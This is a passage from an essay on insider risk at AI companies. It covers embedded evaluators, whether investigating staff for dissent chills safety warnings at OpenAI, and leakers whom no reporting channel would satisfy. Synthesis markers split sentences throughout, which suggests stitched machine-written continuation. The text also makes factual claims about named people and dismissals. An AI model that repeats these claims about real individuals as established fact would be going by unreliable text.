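Embedding evaluators also creates new insiders. Six more people can now read some of Anthropic's secrets, and many people who choose this work have strong views about AI. They probably add little risk compared with a company's own staff, and their organisations would lose their access and much of their reputation if an evaluator leaked.

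### Does watching for dissent silence safety warnings?

Korbak and colleagues argue that safety staff see dangers before anyone else, and that their freedom to discuss those dangers without fear is a safety measure. Abrupt dismissals for disputed reasons leave everyone else unsure what is allowed. Forlini reports that Wang was blunter, telling the remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be dismissed next.

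The way a company investigates may frighten people as much as the result. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. Many people use disappearing messages for innocent reasons, and an employee who reads about the dismissals might stop talking to outside researchers altogether.

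Even a modest fear of speaking up could make a warning much less likely. In the earlier example, where only ten people could read about a training method, there was a 40% chance that someone would notice a dangerous flaw. If half of the people who noticed kept quiet, the chance of a warning would fall to 22%.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed the three for raising concerns, and a company must be able to enforce its information rules on safety staff, who can often read more than their colleagues. If criticism protected employees from investigation, someone about to be caught leaking could start criticising the company. Stubben and Welch mention a similar risk with hotlines, where an employee who expects to be dismissed might file a complaint to gain legal protection. Hundreds of OpenAI employees, including its chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which is evidence that the company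 tolerates dissent.

Even if OpenAI dismissed these employees for a real breach, the remaining staff can't see the evidence and may have learned to keep quiet. Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar dispute, in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor most of her former colleagues can tell who is right.

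A company can reduce the damage by investigating what people do with files rather than what they think. An alert about an unusual download would apply equally to critics and enthusiasts. Clear rules would help too. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. Such rules would also make it easier for OpenAI to show that someone had knowingly broken them.

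Nobody yet knows how large the chilling effect is, because withheld warnings leave no record. The quarterly summaries that directors receive under SB 53 might offer a clue. A sharp fall in internal reports after the dismissals could be due to fear, but it could also be due to fewer problems or more cautious testing.

### Leakers whom no channel would satisfy

An insider who believes everyone should have access to advanced AI has nothing for a hotline to investigate. The company already knows the argument and has decided against it. A state official can investigate a hidden danger but can't order the company to publish its model weights, and an embedded evaluator who published them would also be leaking them. Releasing older models might satisfy some of these insiders, but that is a business decision rather than a whistleblowing channel.

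Reporting channels are just as useless for preventing leaks by someone who is loyal to a foreign state, or by an engineer like the fictional Marcus, who wants to keep a particular model. Jack Teixeira wanted his friends to admire him, which an anonymous report would not have achieved.

Rewards could appeal to mercenary insiders, but regulators offer them only for evidence of wrongdoing. American financial regulators pay whistleblowers, including outsiders, and Stubben and Welch found that accounting complaints became a smaller share of hotline reports after Congress introduced these payments in 2010. Some people may have taken their complaints to the regulator for the money, though the share would also have fallen if other kinds of complaints had increased. A regulator might pay Dana for proof that her company hid the failed safety tests, but it would have no reason to pay her for the training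 method in the same file, which a competitor would buy.
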